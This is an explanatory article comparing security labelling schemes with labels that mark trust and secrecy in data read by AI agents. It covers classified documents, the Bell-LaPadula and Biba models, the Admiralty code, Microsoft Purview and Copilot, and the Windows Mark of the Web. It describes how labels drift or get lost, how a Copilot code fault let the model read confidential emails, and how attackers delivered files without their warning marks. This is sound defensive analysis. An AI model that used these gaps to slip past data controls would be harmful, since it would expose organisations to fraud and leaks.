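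A newer scheme suggests how long a large organisation can take to adopt labels. Since 2010, agencies have been supposed to apply common marks to "controlled unclassified information", such as private or commercially sensitive records. They had until the end of 2020 to issue a policy, but by the end of fiscal year 2024 only half of the 82 agencies had finished one, and 41% had protected their information systems as the scheme requires. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to complete its policy at the end of 2029. The pandemic caused some of the delay, and many agencies slowed down because the White House was considering new rules.

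### Why people label too high

Under the order, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need, and must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about the level. Overclassification was still one of the main concerns in the *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on what to release.

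Officials' incentives explain much of this. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that disclosing a document would do harm. Let L be the penalty the official would face for that harm, and c the penalty for classifying a harmless document. An official who considers only these penalties will classify when the expected penalty for releasing the document is larger than the expected penalty for classifying it:

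p × L > (1 − p) × c.

If nobody punishes needless secrecy, c is zero, and the slightest risk is enough. The order encourages staff to challenge doubtful labels and forbids retaliation, but a challenge still takes time and may annoy a superior. Harper proposes two measures that would raise c: financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and awards for staff whose challenges succeed.

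Vague standards add to the problem. Harper describes cases in which the State Department approves a document for release but the CIA insists that it stay secret, and attributes these disputes to the lack of an objective definition of damage to national security. Officials can also gain from secrecy. The order forbids them to classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily check whether they comply. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed a law that would let the defense secretary withhold controlled unclassified information from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. The law would give officials a new reason to mark information as controlled.

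A company that labels data for agents may face the opposite pressure, to trust too much. When an untrusted label blocks an honest payment, the supplier complains and an employee asks for a looser rule, but data wrongly labelled as trusted causes no trouble until a thief exploits it. Most Claude Code users had at some point turned off at least some permission prompts, which suggests that people readily give up protection when it interrupts their work. The history of overclassification is therefore a better guide to errors in confidentiality labels than to errors in integrity labels.

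Overclassified documents also stay secret for a long time. Officials must set a declassification date, normally no more than 10 years away and at most 25, with a few exceptions such as the identities of spies. The 9/11 Commission wanted its records public, but a 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to the president before the attacks stayed classified until their 25th anniversary in September 2026. Its release followed nearly two decades of advocacy, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026).

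Removing old labels takes a lot of work. In fiscal year 2024, the equivalent of 1,384 full-time agency staff worked mainly on declassification. Some agencies are now testing software to help. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has turned its classification guide into a searchable online tool, and the CIA has shown the board programs that speed up its reviews. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Defense Department began introducing a new system for handling classified information.

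### Bell-LaPadula, Biba and the drift of labels

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research company MITRE, expressed the secrecy rules as mathematics so that a computer could enforce them. Let L(s) be the secrecy level of a program s, and L(o) the level of a file o. Leaving out the further limits on who needs to know what, their model has two main rules:

- s may read o only if L(o) ≤ L(s).
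- s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

The first rule stops a program with a Confidential clearance from opening a Secret file. The second stops a program working at the Secret level from copying what it has read into a public file, even if an attacker controls the program. GitHub Next's secrecy tags follow the second rule. Because this rule also stops a program from writing a harmless public note, real systems need trusted programs or people who are allowed to move information to a lower level.

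Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, turned the rules upside down a few years later to protect integrity. Let I stand for a level of integrity, with higher meaning more trustworthy. Under Biba's strict policy:

- s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o).
- s may write to o only if I(o) ≤ I(s).

A payment program with high integrity could then never open a stranger's email. That is safe, but an agent that has to read the post could hardly work this way. Biba also described a low-water-mark policy, in which a program may read anything but falls to the level of the worst thing it has read:

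I(s) becomes min(I(s), I(o)).

A tainted context in FIDES follows the same rule.

Trust labels drift downwards under this policy because a minimum can fall but never rise. Suppose, for illustration, that each item an agent reads has an independent 5% chance of being untrusted. The chance that the agent's context is still trusted after n items is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% after 20 items and under 1% after 100. Secrecy labels drift upwards because a combined document takes the highest level among its parts, and both kinds of drift can happen even when officials are neither careless nor frightened.

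LOMAC, a system that Timothy Fraser published in 2000, applied the low-water-mark policy to Linux and showed a practical problem with it. A program might open an important file for writing, read something from the internet, and then be unable to write to the file. Agents have the same problem when reading a newsletter early in a task blocks them from making a payment at the end.

Designers of such systems can slow the drift by starting a fresh program for each task, labelling smaller pieces, or letting an authorised person change a label. The counterparts for agents are, respectively, a new context, a variable that hides one field, and an endorsement. A clerk can copy one unclassified paragraph from a report and leave the rest, but labelling smaller pieces helps an agent only if the software keeps the other pieces out of its context.

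### Grading the source apart from the information

Classification levels give no indication of whether a report is true. Intelligence services use a separate grade for that, often called the Admiralty code because British naval intelligence developed it around the Second World War. NATO countries still use versions of it. An analyst gives the source a letter and the information a number:

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
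|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth unknown |

This system is the closest human precedent for labelling items by how far an agent should believe them. The supplier's March email might get B6: B because the supplier is usually right about its own affairs, and 6 because nobody has checked the new account number. If an employee phones the supplier on a known number and confirms the change, the grade becomes B1. If the supplier later discovers that its mailbox was broken into, the company can lower the letter for everything sent from the mailbox during the break-in. The number can stay at 1 because the change was confirmed by phone.

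Software needs to handle the last grade on each scale carefully. F means that nobody has judged the source, so a policy that treats F as worse than E would trust a new supplier less than one known to lie.

Experiments have found that people struggle to grade a source and its information separately. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) examined reports from a US Army exercise. Nearly nine in ten had matching grades, such as B2 or C3, so the number rarely added anything to the letter. Some of that agreement is reasonable, because good sources usually supply good information. But if analysts almost always choose matching grades, the code can't identify cases where a good source sends something false.

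Readers also disagree about what the grades mean. Samet (1975), in *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, asked US Army officers to convert grades into probabilities, and they gave widely different figures for the same grade. When a report had grades for both its source and its information, the information grade influenced the officers more.

In *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (2023), Mandel, Irwin and colleagues ran two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. The analysts estimated the probability that information was accurate for every combination of source grade and information grade, at two levels of classification. When the two grades were further apart, the analysts agreed less with one another, and each was less consistent when judging the same combination again.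 The classification level had no significant effect, so the analysts apparently did not take secrecy as a sign of truth.

The groups were small and judged grades without a real report, so analysts with a full file might do better. But the groups were least consistent when a source with a good record made a claim that nothing else supported, which is the kind of case that matters most for fraud.

An agent's software could avoid the readers' part of this problem. A payment policy can require that the account number be graded 1, whatever the letter, and the software will apply that rule the same way every time. A model that only reads "B6" beside the email may do no better than the analysts, since reliability labels did little to change models' answers in Yang and colleagues' tests. Somebody still has to assign the grades, and a clerk who gives every email from a known supplier B2 will defeat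 even a strict policy.

### Sensitivity labels in companies

Many companies label documents with Microsoft Purview, whose sensitivity labels have names such as "General" or "Highly Confidential". A label is stored in the file's metadata and moves with it. It can encrypt the file or just mark it so that other software can apply a rule. An employee can choose the label, or software can apply a default label or choose one after finding a pattern such as a credit card number. By default, automatic labelling doesn't replace a label that an employee chose.

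Controls that rely on labels miss files that have none. Microsoft plans a control that would keep sensitive but unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Cowork, one of its AI products, if an earlier scan has classified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release date. Companies that already use labels evidently still have enough unlabelled sensitive content to need this control.

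Microsoft's assistant Copilot also shows employees only the files they already have permission to open, but security experts worry that those permissions can be too broad, as John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. A forgotten folder that anyone in the company can open did little harm while nobody knew where to look, but Copilot can find it in seconds. An agent that takes its confidentiality labels from existing permissions would inherit the same mistakes.

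A label also has no effect unless a rule refers to it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot refers to that label. DLP, or data loss prevention, is Microsoft's name for rules that restrict what people and software may do with sensitive data. Bertram adds that even when a rule is in place, data can still leak through citations, file titles and files that users upload with their prompts.

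Label inheritance has improved. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) explains that since July 2026 a file made by Copilot takes the highest label among the data it used. Kusenberg asked Copilot to turn a Highly Confidential conversation about an invented company takeover into a Word report, and the report was labelled Highly Confidential without any action by the user. This highest-label rule is the join in an ordinary office product, although one demonstration can't show how often it fails.

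Label inheritance doesn't yet cover every kind of Copilot output. When a user saves a spoken summary of documents to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, the audio takes the strictest label among its sources, according to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026). Audio that stays in a Copilot notebook has no label. Each new feature that creates content from existing data needs its own code to pass the label on.

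All these labels protect secrets, so none of them would flag the supplier's email as a risk. In August 2026 Microsoft previewed a control based on where an email comes from. Administrators can use it to stop Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted emails in its answers (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The control is off by default. It resembles GitHub's integrity filter and has the same drawback, since a company's employees may need answers about what suppliers have written.

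### The Copilot fault of early 2026

In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although their companies had set a rule to prevent it. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) dates the first customer report to 21 January and says a fix was rolling out by 10 February.

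The same article includes a test of the rule after the fix. Its author sent a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. A rule that protects a confidential document's contents may still reveal that the document exists.

The harm was probably limited. According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft maintained that nobody received a summary of an email they weren't already allowed to read. But a model could still receive confidential text that the company had meant to keep from it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the two folders presumably held whole conversations, including messages from other people.

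This fault is relevant to the claim that fixed rules are more dependable than a model's judgement, because the software failed to apply a correct policy to correctly labelled data. The guarantee in FIDES also depends on the enforcing code working and on every route to the data passing through it. Every mail user has a Sent Items folder, so an ordinary test should have found the gap.

The failure was also easier to trace and repair than a judge's mistakes. It affected the same two folders regardless of how the emails were worded, and a single code change fixed it for everyone. A company could list the labelled emails in those folders to find out what Copilot might have read. The case is less informative about attacks, because the rule failed without anyone having to deceive the system.

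### The mark Windows puts on downloaded files

Windows has an integrity label called the Mark of the Web. Since a 2004 update to Windows XP, browsers and mail programs have been able to attach this short hidden note to each file that comes from the internet. The note contains a line such as "ZoneId=3", where 3 stands for the internet, and can also hold the address the file came from.

Other programs read the mark when somebody opens the file, which may be months later. Windows can show a warning, and Word opens the document in a restricted mode. In 2022 Microsoft also began blocking macros (small programs inside Office documents) in files with the mark. A person can remove the mark by ticking "Unblock" in the file's properties, which amounts to endorsing the file. Like the combined designs for agents, the scheme records origin on arrival and applies a fixed rule when the file is used.

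Attackers responded by looking for ways to deliver a file without its mark. They often put it inside an archive or a disk image, because the mark on the container did not always reach the files that came out:

| How the file arrived | Why the mark was missing | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| On a USB stick with an older file system | The file system has nowhere to store the note | Nothing; the copy still loses the mark |
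| Inside a disk image | Windows didn't apply the image's mark to its contents | Windows update, November 2022 |
| As a read-only file in a ZIP archive | Windows couldn't attach the note to a read-only file | Windows update, November 2022 |
| In an archive opened with 7-Zip | The program didn't pass the mark on | An option in version 22.00 in 2022, off by default |
| In an archive inside another archive, opened with 7-Zip | The mark didn't reach the files in the inner archive | Version 24.09, November 2024 |

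The security company Trend Micro found that attackers had used the last gap against Ukrainian organisations from September 2024, before a fix existed. 7-Zip doesn't update itself, so the fix reached a computer only when somebody installed the new version.

These failures are strong evidence of how labels get lost. Anything extracted from a marked archive should obviously carry the mark, but Microsoft couldn't enforce that rule alone. Every independent program that unpacks, copies or converts files had to implement it, and attackers needed only one that didn't. An agent's data passes through a similar chain of mail exporters, document converters, indexing software and memory tools, often from different developers.

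A label can also stay on a file without leading to a warning. In 2022 criminals spread ransomware in marked files with deliberately malformed digital signatures. The signature caused an error in SmartScreen, the Windows component that checks marked files, and Windows then opened the file without a warning. Microsoft fixed this in December, but Google's Threat Analysis Group soon found the same criminals using a different malformed signature. Google's researchers said the first fix was too narrow to remove the underlying cause. Microsoft released a second fix in March 2023. A check that warned the user after any error would have stopped both versions.

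Even a program that passes the mark on may drop the record of where the file came from. In 2025 the archive program WinRAR added an option that keeps the zone number but removes the web address, to protect the user's privacy. The warning still appears, but a company that later learns a website was distributing malware can't use the mark to find which of its files came from there.

The mark is a closer precedent for an agent's integrity label than a Secret stamp is, because software attaches and reads it, and it concerns danger rather than secrecy. But it was designed for files that people open or run. If a clerk opens the supplier's letter in Word and copies the new account number into the supplier records, Windows doesn't mark the number.
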